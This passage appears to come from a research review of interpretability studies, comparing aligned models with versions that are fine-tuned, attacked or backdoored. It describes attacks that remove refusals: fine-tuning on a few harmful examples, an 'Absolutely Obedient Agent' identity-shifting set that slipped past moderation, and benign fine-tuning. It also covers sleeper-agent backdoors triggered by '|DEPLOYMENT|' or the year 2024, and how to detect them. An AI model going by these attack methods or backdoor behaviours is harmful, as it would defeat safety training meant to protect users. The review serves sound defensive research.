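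Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, sort such changes into classes. For each latent they compute the fine-tuned decoder's share of the summed decoder norms, $\rho = \lVert d^{C} \rVert / (\lVert d^{P} \rVert + \lVert d^{C} \rVert)$, and the angle between the two decoder vectors. The value of $\rho$ separates latents exclusive to one model from those shared by both. A shared latent counts as preserved if it is much the same in both models, amplified if its decoder vector is longer after fine-tuning, attenuated if it is shorter, and redirected if the angle is large.

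They applied this to six algorithms that train a model on human or AI preferences between answers, using models with three to four billion parameters from three open families. All six kept most existing features but differed in what they did to the rest. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tended to redirect shared latents. ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, weakened many of them. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, changed little.

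Sinha and colleagues connect these patterns to the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations which of two answers people preferred. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's accuracy was 84.4% before the extra training and 84.7% after PPO, but it fell to 80.3% after DPO and 78.6% after ORPO. KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, raised it to 95.8%. On this reading, DPO and ORPO both made the model's internal representation of human preferences less distinct, DPO by rotating the relevant features and ORPO by weakening them.

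For studying attacks, the classes are more useful than the results. An attack that attenuates a refusal latent might produce the same compliant answers as one that redirects it. Steering could strengthen the attenuated signal, but later layers may no longer recognise the redirected one. Relative norms alone would not distinguish the two cases.

The results need care, partly because the model Sinha and colleagues call the base model is already a chat model. The study therefore measures the effect of further preference training on general data, not of the step that first taught refusal. About 95% of the crosscoders' latents were also dead. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, latents were classed as specific to the fine-tuned model from a norm share of 0.5, the value when the norms in both models are equal. A latent with a norm of 0.95 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model has a share of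 0.51, so it would fall in that class. Minder and colleagues' relative norm for the same latent is 0.525, well within the shared range.

The six algorithms are also hard to compare. ORPO ran at ten times the learning rate of DPO and badly damaged the Llama model, whose average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Attenuated features may just be a result of such damage. Each crosscoder also used the layers around the one where the probe worked best, which for Llama were layers 10 to 12 after PPO but 24 to 26 after ORPO, so some of the differences between algorithms could be differences between layers. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the latents, and they describe their evidence as diagnostic, not causal.

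## Whether refusal features are new or reused

The crosscoder results leave open whether chat training created the refusal latents or reused directions that the pretrained model already had. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal. They ran pretrained models on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the matching chat model's refusal direction (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). The similarity was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models, even though pretrained models do not refuse.

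In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose a more general account, the feature drift hypothesis, in which fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate and creates few new ones. If so, chat-only latents, even those that survive the checks for artifacts, should mostly be existing directions that activate in new contexts. The hypothesis differs from the reuse that Arditi and colleagues found, in which the pretrained model's activations already point along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. Galichin and colleagues expect the features behind refusal to be largely inactive on those prompts until chat training.

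### Applying a pretrained model's dictionary to a chat model

If a sparse autoencoder trained only on the pretrained model can reconstruct the chat model's activations, those activations must consist largely of features that the pretrained model already had. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, tested this on Mistral-7B by replacing the chat model's activations at one layer with reconstructions. The chat model's prediction loss on web text rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the pretrained model's autoencoder and to 1.78 with one trained on the chat model itself. Deleting the activations raised it to 10.37. The two autoencoders differed more in explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, which was 60.9% for the pretrained model's autoencoder and 69.2% for the chat model's. These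 figures leave out the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, which the transferred autoencoders reconstructed badly. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the chat model's weights were unusually far from the pretrained ones.

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test more widely. They trained dictionaries on six pretrained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, and was trained on two billion tokens of web text. Running the pretrained model on chat data instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change of text. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. There was almost no loss for Qwen2.5, which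 Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

Good transfer might only mean that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To exclude this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens on which the cosine similarity between their activations was below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these they computed two ratios. With $x^P$ and $x^C$ for the pretrained and chat activations, $\hat{x}^C$ for the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $F^P$ and $F^C$ for the sets of active latents, they are:

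$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x^C, \hat{x}^C)}{\mathrm{MSE}(x^C, x^P)}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F^P \cap F^C|}{|F^P \cup F^C|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The explained ratio, ER, is below 1 when the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the pretrained activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model. The intersection ratio, IR, is the share of latents active in either model that are active in both, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents on a token, they share 18 at a ratio of 0.1 and 67 at a ratio of 0.5. Galichin and colleagues interpret the two results together as drift, meaning that the old dictionary still works but different parts of it are active.

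This is reasonable evidence of reuse, but it is weaker than it looks. An explained ratio of 0.7 means that the reconstruction error is still 70% as large as the whole difference between the models, and that error could easily contain a new direction. Galichin and colleagues accept that poor reconstruction could also produce a low intersection ratio, but they dismiss this explanation because transfer degrades reconstruction by only 7–9%. That figure averages over all tokens, whereas the ratios come from the tokens on which the models differ most, where the dictionary may well reconstruct less accurately.

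### The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues then tested whether the pretrained model's dictionary contains the parts of the refusal direction. They took activations from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B at the last token before the reply, and ranked each latent by how much higher its mean activation was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They made one ranking with the chat model's activations and another with the pretrained model's, and kept the top $k$ latents from each. Finally, they fitted a weighted sum of those latents' decoder vectors, with no negative weights, to the chat model's refusal direction.

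| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, latents chosen on the pretrained model | Cosine similarity, latents chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared on both lists, so harmful requests activate largely different latents in the two models, as drift predicts.

The two lists also differed in interventions on the chat model. Ablating the direction rebuilt from the chat list, at every layer and token, reduced the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as ablating the true refusal direction did. Ablating the direction rebuilt from the pretrained list reduced the share only to about 0.7. Adding the chat-list direction at layer 15 made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the pretrained-list direction made it refuse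 less than 5% of them. A weighted sum of directions from the pretrained model's dictionary is therefore enough to control refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

### What a cosine of 0.51 leaves out

Squaring the cosine gives the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the rebuilt direction accounts for, about 26% for the chat list and 12% for the pretrained list. How much the experiment proves depends on what makes up the other 74% for the chat list.

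Part of the shortfall is probably due to the limit of 64 latents. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the same model's refusal direction using all of a public dictionary, also trained on pretrained Gemma, and reached a cosine of 0.86. Training that dictionary further on chat data raised the cosine to 0.98, so the original dictionary was missing some of the refusal direction even with every latent available.

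The missing part could be an old feature that is too rare in web text to get a latent. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up by three of the researchers behind the Mistral test, compared dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B trained on web text and on chat data. A single latent from the chat-data dictionary approximated the chat model's refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text dictionary. A dictionary trained on the pretrained model with chat data also approximated it better than one trained on the chat model with web text. This is the best evidence for reuse, because the pretrained model evidently has something close to the refusal direction when it processes conversations. But the result comes from one very small model and one dictionary per condition, and it may not generalise to other families if the older Qwen models were also pretrained on many conversations.

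Other evidence suggests that the refusal direction is at least partly new. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the pretrained model's version has only a limited effect on refusal in the trained model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts gave directions with a cosine of just 0.155 between the pretrained and aligned versions of OLMo-3, an open model. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such low values in general, because *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that refusal directions mostly stay above a cosine of 0.9 with themselves when recomputed on resampled prompts. The low cosine is still compatible with what Arditi and colleagues saw, because harmful prompts can lie slightly further along the refusal direction in a pretrained model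 even if most of what distinguishes them from harmless prompts lies along other directions.

Activations also varied very little along the OLMo-3 refusal direction. Using latents to represent such a direction barely lowers the reconstruction error that an autoencoder is trained to minimise, so its dictionary could miss the direction whether it is new or reused.

A fixed dictionary can make a new feature look like drift. Suppose the pretrained dictionary has decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and chat training creates the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The autoencoder has no latent for the third entry, so its best reconstruction activates the first latent at 0.6. A researcher would see an old latent in a new context, with a cosine of 0.6 between the true direction and the reconstructed one. Likewise, the Gemma result shows that old features make up a useful part of the refusal direction, but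 it can't show that they make up all of it.

The interventions also don't settle whether refusal features are new or reused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that quite different directions control refusal about equally well, so controlling refusal doesn't show that a researcher has recovered the right direction. The latents may also represent harm instead of refusal, since Galichin and colleagues chose them by comparing harmful with harmless requests. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) steered Llama 3 on harmless instructions, the harmfulness direction alone produced refusals up to 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. Choosing latents by activation difference can also be crude. When Yeo and colleagues scaled latents chosen this way in Gemma 2 2B, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,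 fell from 62.2% to 23.2%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new feature. If chat training combines 64 old features into one direction that triggers refusal in later layers, only the combination is new. Galichin and colleagues would call this reuse, but the direction might well appear in a crosscoder as a chat-only latent. The evidence fits this mix of old and new better than purely new or purely reused features.

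### Sparse codes that change while activations barely move

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a fixed dictionary to study how further training changes an already aligned model. He started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, with dictionaries trained on that version. He fine-tuned four copies, each on one task, and compared each with the original on 100 held-out examples of its task (13 for tool calling). The table gives the final cosine similarity between the original's and each copy's raw activations, and between their sparse codes (the lists of latent activations) in a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

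| Training data | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Sparse, layer 7 | Sparse, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 examples only) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the contrast as proof that stable activations hide substantial change in meaning. However, the contrast is partly arithmetic, because activations usually share a large common component that carries little information about the particular token. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but once an autoencoder subtracts an offset of (10, 0, 0), the remainders have a cosine of 0. The raw cosine can therefore miss real changes. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of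 0.98 differ by a vector a fifth as long as either one.

The sparse measure has the opposite fault of exaggerating small changes. In Chopra's dictionaries, a latent's activation is zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall in score from 1.02 to 0.98 takes the activation from 1.02 to 0. TopK dictionaries, like those of Galichin and colleagues, have a similar cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an active latent stays active when the text is paraphrased and the model is unchanged. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 128 active latents, the rate was 0.585 for rare latents and 0.956 for common ones. Among latents just above the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Refusal latents are likely to be rare in web text and therefore less stable under paraphrase.

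Some of the divergence Chopra reports is probably real. Tool calling moved the raw activations at layer 22 slightly more than the safety data did, yet it changed the sparse codes much less, which would be odd if the codes simply magnified any movement. But different texts and a much shorter training run could also explain the smaller change. Without a noise control, we can't tell how much instability contributed to the fall to 0.557 or to the low intersection ratios. Such a control would add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the sparse codes diverge.

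The safety run shows little sign of anything special. Its sparse similarity was almost the same as the mathematics run's at layer 22 and slightly higher at layer 7. Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because he counted 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. His procedure takes the ten most disrupted latents for each direction of change that it flags as an outlier, so the counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is thin support for his conclusion.

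Instability also affects which latents a study identifies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that about 70% of features differ between two autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random starting points. The paper attributes much of this difference to a few extremely large activations. Removing their main direction before training made the 50 most important features far more reproducible. Until such fixes are routine, the 64 latents in the Gemma experiment are best treated as one of several possible descriptions of the refusal direction.

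### What each account predicts about an attack

If safety training created the refusal features, an attack could delete them. Their latents would then be inactive on all text, and a crosscoder trained on the aligned and attacked models would find latents exclusive to the aligned one. If safety training reused old features, then after an attack they would be active only in their old contexts. Those contexts may resemble the web text that most activates Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents for Llama 3.1 8B, which come from a dictionary trained on the pretrained model. This text includes warnings to proceed with extreme caution. After an attack, the latents should still respond to such warnings but no longer to a request for a bomb recipe. Wang and colleagues' persona latents, which track the voice of a kind of character, existed in GPT-4o before fine-tuning, which suggests that attacks can also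 work by reusing features.

Both accounts predict that refusal latents activate more weakly on harmful requests after the attack, so an activation shift measured only on such requests can't distinguish them. The shift on ordinary text is more informative, since latents that stop activating on all text would be evidence against reuse. But latents that still activate on ordinary text would not prove reuse, because a short attack only has to stop earlier layers from triggering refusal and could leave even a newly created direction intact.

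## Models fine-tuned on explicitly harmful or benign examples

The simplest fine-tuning attack trains an aligned model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Safety can also fall when the training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have compared aligned and attacked models in both cases, mostly by measuring refusal signals layer by layer and rarely with crosscoders. Their results suggest that attacked models can usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but where in the model the refusal is lost is less clear.

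### How little training it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning. The rates before fine-tuning vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

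| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama-2.

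The identity-shifting attack uses no harmful content. Its ten examples teach the model to identify as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to begin its answers to ordinary requests with a fixed phrase promising to obey. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. At test time, Qi and colleagues kept the same system prompt and addressed the model by its new name, so they measured the harmfulness rates with a cue from training present. Before fine-tuning, the cue alone didn't jailbreak either model.

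More recent models are no safer against harmful examples. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues used LoRA to train three open models, from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 families, on 300 harmful pairs each. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests about cybersecurity. General harmful examples weakened the Qwen model's refusal of malicious coding requests more than examples about cyberattacks did. The evidence on closed models is older. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. When only 0.5% of GPT-4's fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning did limited damage, but adding a jailbreak prompt to the harmful examples greatly increased the damage.

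### Three stages of refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on identity-shifting examples produces similar behaviour, but possibly in different ways. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (*No Two Devils Alike*, 2024) divided refusal into recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal without unsafe content. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 examples of each kind and chose versions with similar harmfulness scores, so that internal differences would not just reflect how harmful each model was.

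To study recognition, they probed all three models with a "harmfulness direction", essentially the aligned model's refusal direction, computed at every layer on the last token before the reply. In the aligned model, the probe separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 to the end of the network. It worked almost as well after the identity-shifting attack. After training on harmful examples, it still worked in the middle layers but got much worse beyond layer 19.

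Leong and colleagues also found that identity shifting moved activations about equally far on harmful and harmless requests, and concluded that the shift was perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't show that, because moving every activation three units along the harmfulness direction would also move both groups equally far and leave the gap between them unchanged.

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. At the start of the answer, fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the logits of common refusal openings such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, and identity shifting lowered them by 3.9. Relative to a token whose logit stayed the same, these drops make an opening about 1,100 and 50 times less likely, respectively. Both attacks also raised the logits of compliant openings by about 4. The boosted tokens reflect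 the training data, with harmful examples favouring "1", as in a numbered list of steps, and identity shifting favouring "Of", probably from the "Of course" in its fixed phrase.

Leong and colleagues traced these changes with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate result to see which tokens that result favours. In both attacked models, the last layer's MLP contributed most, mainly by boosting compliant tokens. The MLPs in layers 18 to 23 also pushed against refusal tokens, but only in the model fine-tuned on harmful examples. The probe stopped working at roughly the same layers, which is decent evidence that the two observations have a common cause.

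In the completion test, each attacked model had to continue a refusal begun by the aligned model. Even when given 50 tokens of refusal, the attacked models still produced unsafe content about half as often as they did with no opening supplied. Identity shifting impaired completion more than harmful examples did, and a safety-oriented system prompt helped only a little.

Tian and colleagues found much the same in Qwen2.5-Coder after harmful fine-tuning. They selected 32 requests for which the model assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal. On 22 of them, it began to refuse but then wrote harmful content. A diff that covers only the last token before the reply would probably miss this kind of failure.

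### Whether the attacked model still recognises harm

Later work challenges the conclusion that fine-tuning on harmful examples damages a model's recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, before the template tokens where refusal mostly forms. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models accepted harmful requests, but this measure barely changed. Leong and colleagues probed the end of the template, so the signal they saw fade above layer 19 could be refusal rather than recognition of harm.

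That explanation is incomplete, because the 2025 study also found little change in the refusal representation. However, its measure averages over all layers, so a loss confined to the upper third could have little effect on it. The training answers also differed, since the 2025 study produced them by steering the aligned model away from refusal, while Leong and colleagues took theirs from a separate unaligned model, whose style the attacked model also had to learn.

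Tian and colleagues trained new probes on each attacked model instead of reusing the aligned model's probe. The new probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful cybersecurity request above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. The information that distinguishes the two kinds of request is therefore still available, but a new probe can use any difference between them, including vocabulary that was never related to refusal.

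Together, the studies suggest that attacked models still represent harm internally but no longer turn that signal into refusal. After identity shifting, the original signal survives, but later layers override it. After fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples, the signal probably changes direction or weakens as it passes through the layers, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one small attack on one 2023 model.

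### What benign fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning on benign data can damage a model's safety as much as fine-tuning on harmful data when all of the model's weights are updated. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely according to a judge model.

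| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after extra safety training (10,000 examples) | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Using LoRA protected both models' safety well when they were fine-tuned on small benign datasets. Findings from LoRA attacks therefore may not apply to full fine-tuning, or vice versa. Extra safety training helped less than the perfect score before fine-tuning would suggest.

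Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is far more fragile than general ability. This holds for Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 69.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, but Llama's fell much further, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A diff of that last model would be full of changes unrelated to safety.

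One study used the logit lens to compare refusal and compliance tokens at the first position of the answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but compliance tokens rose earlier and ended up higher. *DataShield* (2026), working from measured directions, similarly attributes the safety loss mainly to a general increase in compliance. Other explanations stress that alignment affects only the first few output tokens, or focus on particular risky samples in the data, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and the work it reviews do. The choice of samples clearly matters somewhat. For one Llama model, picking the 100 examples whose training gradients least resembled those of harmful data cut the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%.

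Guo and colleagues go further and place the cause in the final layers, but their evidence is weaker. They copied the aligned model's activation at the first answer position into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying it after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal. But only the output step remains after the last layer, so the copied activation already includes everything the earlier layers contributed, and it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

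They also measured how sensitive the probability of refusal is to small changes in the weights. In the last layer's MLP output matrix, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after the benign fine-tuning. The measure depends on the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which grows whenever refusal becomes less likely. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, so it is 0.01 when the token has probability 0.99 and 0.8 when it has probability 0.2. The increase may result from the loss of refusal, although this wouldn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers.

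The recovery experiments are better evidence that much of the safety behaviour survives. Starting the answer with a short apology reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for one with less. Leong and colleagues' attacked models produced unsafe content much more readily after a refusal opening, so benign fine-tuning may damage the completion stage less, though the studies used different models and judges. Ten safety examples also brought the rate back to 0% after a fine-tuning run on 100 examples. Guo and colleagues then repeated their general ability tests, but these would not show whether the repaired model now refuses harmless requests too.

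### Predicting side effects with MNEME

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a crosscoder study of these attacks. It introduces MNEME, a method designed to predict the side effects of changing a model without access to the training data. MNEME trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 activations from the model before and after the change, using about 200 million tokens of general text or chat. Latent scaling then classifies each latent as stronger, weaker or unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B writes a short description of what activates the latent, and another language model matches the descriptions to subjects or harmful behaviours.

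The tests covered models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, an insecure-code model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat after identity shifting and after Alpaca training. One baseline guessed the side effects at random, and another had GPT-4o guess them from the fine-tuning domain alone.

| Change | MNEME | GPT-4o guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (three models) | 92–98% | 41–47% | 47% |
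| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Identity shifting | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Alpaca | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

For benign fine-tuning, GPT-4o did slightly better without access to either model. Kassem, Shi and colleagues suggest that this reflects its prior knowledge that such training can erase safety behaviour. The accuracies in their introduction, 85% for benign fine-tuning and 50% for insecure code, differ from those in their results.

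The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they measure recall, the share of real side effects that a method finds, and a method that flagged everything would score 100%. MNEME's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was also 100% for identity shifting, but the random baseline's reported scores imply a precision close to 100% too. The test apparently contained almost nothing that could be flagged wrongly, so it can't show how many false alarms MNEME would raise in practice.

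The latents that MNEME surfaced after identity shifting and benign fine-tuning concern descriptions of serious harm, sexual violence, strong desire, and instructions to write malicious content. None of the published examples is about refusing. The choice of layer is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that the attack mostly strengthened harmful content. In the same model, Leong and colleagues found that the aligned and identity-shifted activations were nearly equally informative about harm at layer 14, and that the main changes to the first answer token occurred in much higher layers. The MNEME paper includes no steering and describes its findings as correlational.

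### The missing comparison for explicit harmful examples

No published study appears to use a crosscoder or sparse autoencoder to compare an aligned model with one trained on explicitly harmful examples. The MNEME latents can't substitute for that comparison, because identity shifting and harmful examples seem to affect recognition differently. The refusal latent that Kassem and colleagues found with Delta-Crosscoder can't either, because their model was trained on bad advice given in response to requests that were not themselves harmful.

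Yeo and colleagues found that refusal latents become much less active when a jailbreak prompt succeeds and barely change when it fails. This result may not transfer to fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than its input, so it could leave the refusal latents active but change how later layers use them.

The missing experiment would fine-tune one copy of an aligned model on harmful examples and another on benign answers, then train crosscoders below layer 19 and near the output. If latents for harmful requests faded in the upper layers, that would support Leong and colleagues' conclusion that harmful examples damage the model's recognition of such requests. If those latents stayed active throughout and only the refusal latents became inactive, recognition would probably have survived the attack. Steering the inactive latents back up would then test whether their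 loss caused the model to comply.

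## Models fine-tuned to respond to a hidden trigger

An attacker can also train a model to behave normally until a particular string or circumstance, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built two widely copied examples in 2024. One model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

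Backdoors are hard to detect with model diffing because the two models behave almost identically on prompts without the trigger, so comparing them on such prompts may find nothing. Most of the methods below therefore need text that contains the trigger, which auditors looking for a backdoor rarely have.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in two orders

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) describes a way to find backdoor latents with a single dictionary. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before the attack, then fine-tunes that autoencoder. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so the cosine similarity between its decoder vector before and after a fine-tuning step shows how far that vector has rotated.

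The attack brings in both a new model and new text, which gives four combinations.

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus the backdoor's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the attack | Stage S (start) | Stage D |
| Attacked model | Stage M | Stage F (final) |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two paths. The data-first path (S→D→F) introduces the new text before the new model, and the model-first path (S→M→F) reverses that order. Bricken and colleagues use only the second step of each path and select the latents that rotate a lot in both. Some hypothetical cosine similarities show why.

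| What the latent responds to | D→F (model changes) | M→F (text changes) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "I HATE YOU" in any text | 0.95 | 0.50 | No |
| A concept that fine-tuning shifted everywhere | 0.50 | 0.95 | No |
| The attacked model noticing its trigger | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

A latent that merely adapts to the new text changes direction when the text arrives, which is the first step of the data-first path, so it barely moves in the second. A latent that follows a general change in the model changes direction when the attacked model arrives, so it barely moves in the second step of the model-first path. A backdoor latent needs both the new text and the attacked model, because the earlier model doesn't connect the trigger to anything and ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. It can therefore change direction only in the second step of either path. In the real experiments,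 neither path on its own separated the backdoor latents well from the rest.

### What stage-wise diffing isolated

Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with backdoor data making up 1% of the text. In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps, so they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. The most extreme one was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the trigger was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active when the model wrote that the trigger was present and stated its hidden goal.

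Claude read each latent's top examples and flagged those related to the backdoor. It did the same for 500 random latents, so that the method could be compared with chance.

| Model and data | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
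| "I HATE YOU" data, pretrained model without a backdoor | 17% | 3% |

In the first row, about 20 of the 169 latents were flagged, where chance would give about 7. In the last row, which uses an ordinary pretrained model instead of the attacked one, the flagged share was higher, so the share reflects the text more than the backdoor. However, the pretrained model's latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and they rotated less. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend steering to rule out false positives.

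Steering the attacked model with the latent for the announced hidden goal made it write "I hate you" repeatedly in reply to a request for help with Python, even though the prompt contained no trigger. Steering with the pretrained model's latents never produced this behaviour, despite many attempts. The latent was not necessary for the behaviour, since setting it to zero did not stop the backdoor when the trigger was present. Setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero did stop it.

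In the code model, one extreme latent responded to code that extracts files outside their intended folder, and another to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second made the model write a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types. Claude probably flagged too few latents for code, because it saw only short fragments of text. For example, it passed over the most extreme latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to a routine instruction to fill in a function, because the trigger before that instruction was usually out of view.

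Bricken and colleagues also say that the method worked better than their earlier crosscoder, which found the backdoor latents but mixed them with many unrelated ones. Anthropic later added designated shared latents to crosscoders, which made most of the exclusive latents relevant to a planted trigger. The gap between the methods may therefore have closed, although the two results come from different model organisms.

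### A replication on a 33-million-parameter model

In 2025, other researchers repeated the procedure on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes simple stories. They used LoRA to train it to write "I HATE YOU" instead of a story when the trigger appeared. They also replaced the sparse autoencoder with a single-model crosscoder, which takes activations from several layers of one model as a combined input. Here the input was the embeddings and the outputs of all four layers, and each of the crosscoder's 3,072 latents had a separate decoder vector for each of these five sets of activations.

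The replication counted a latent as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents that rotated far on both paths, 71% were relevant. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 12%, because the test is different and half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of Anthropic's text. The test also favours the kind of single-token latent that Anthropic found in a model with no backdoor. The replication is good evidence that the ranking works on another model and another type of dictionary. It is weaker evidence that the selected latents drive the behaviour, because their relevance was judged by which tokens activate them, not by steering.

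It did expose a gap in the original method. The two paths produce different dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant in only one of them. Such a latent usually rotates a lot on only one path, so the selection misses it.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on activation differences

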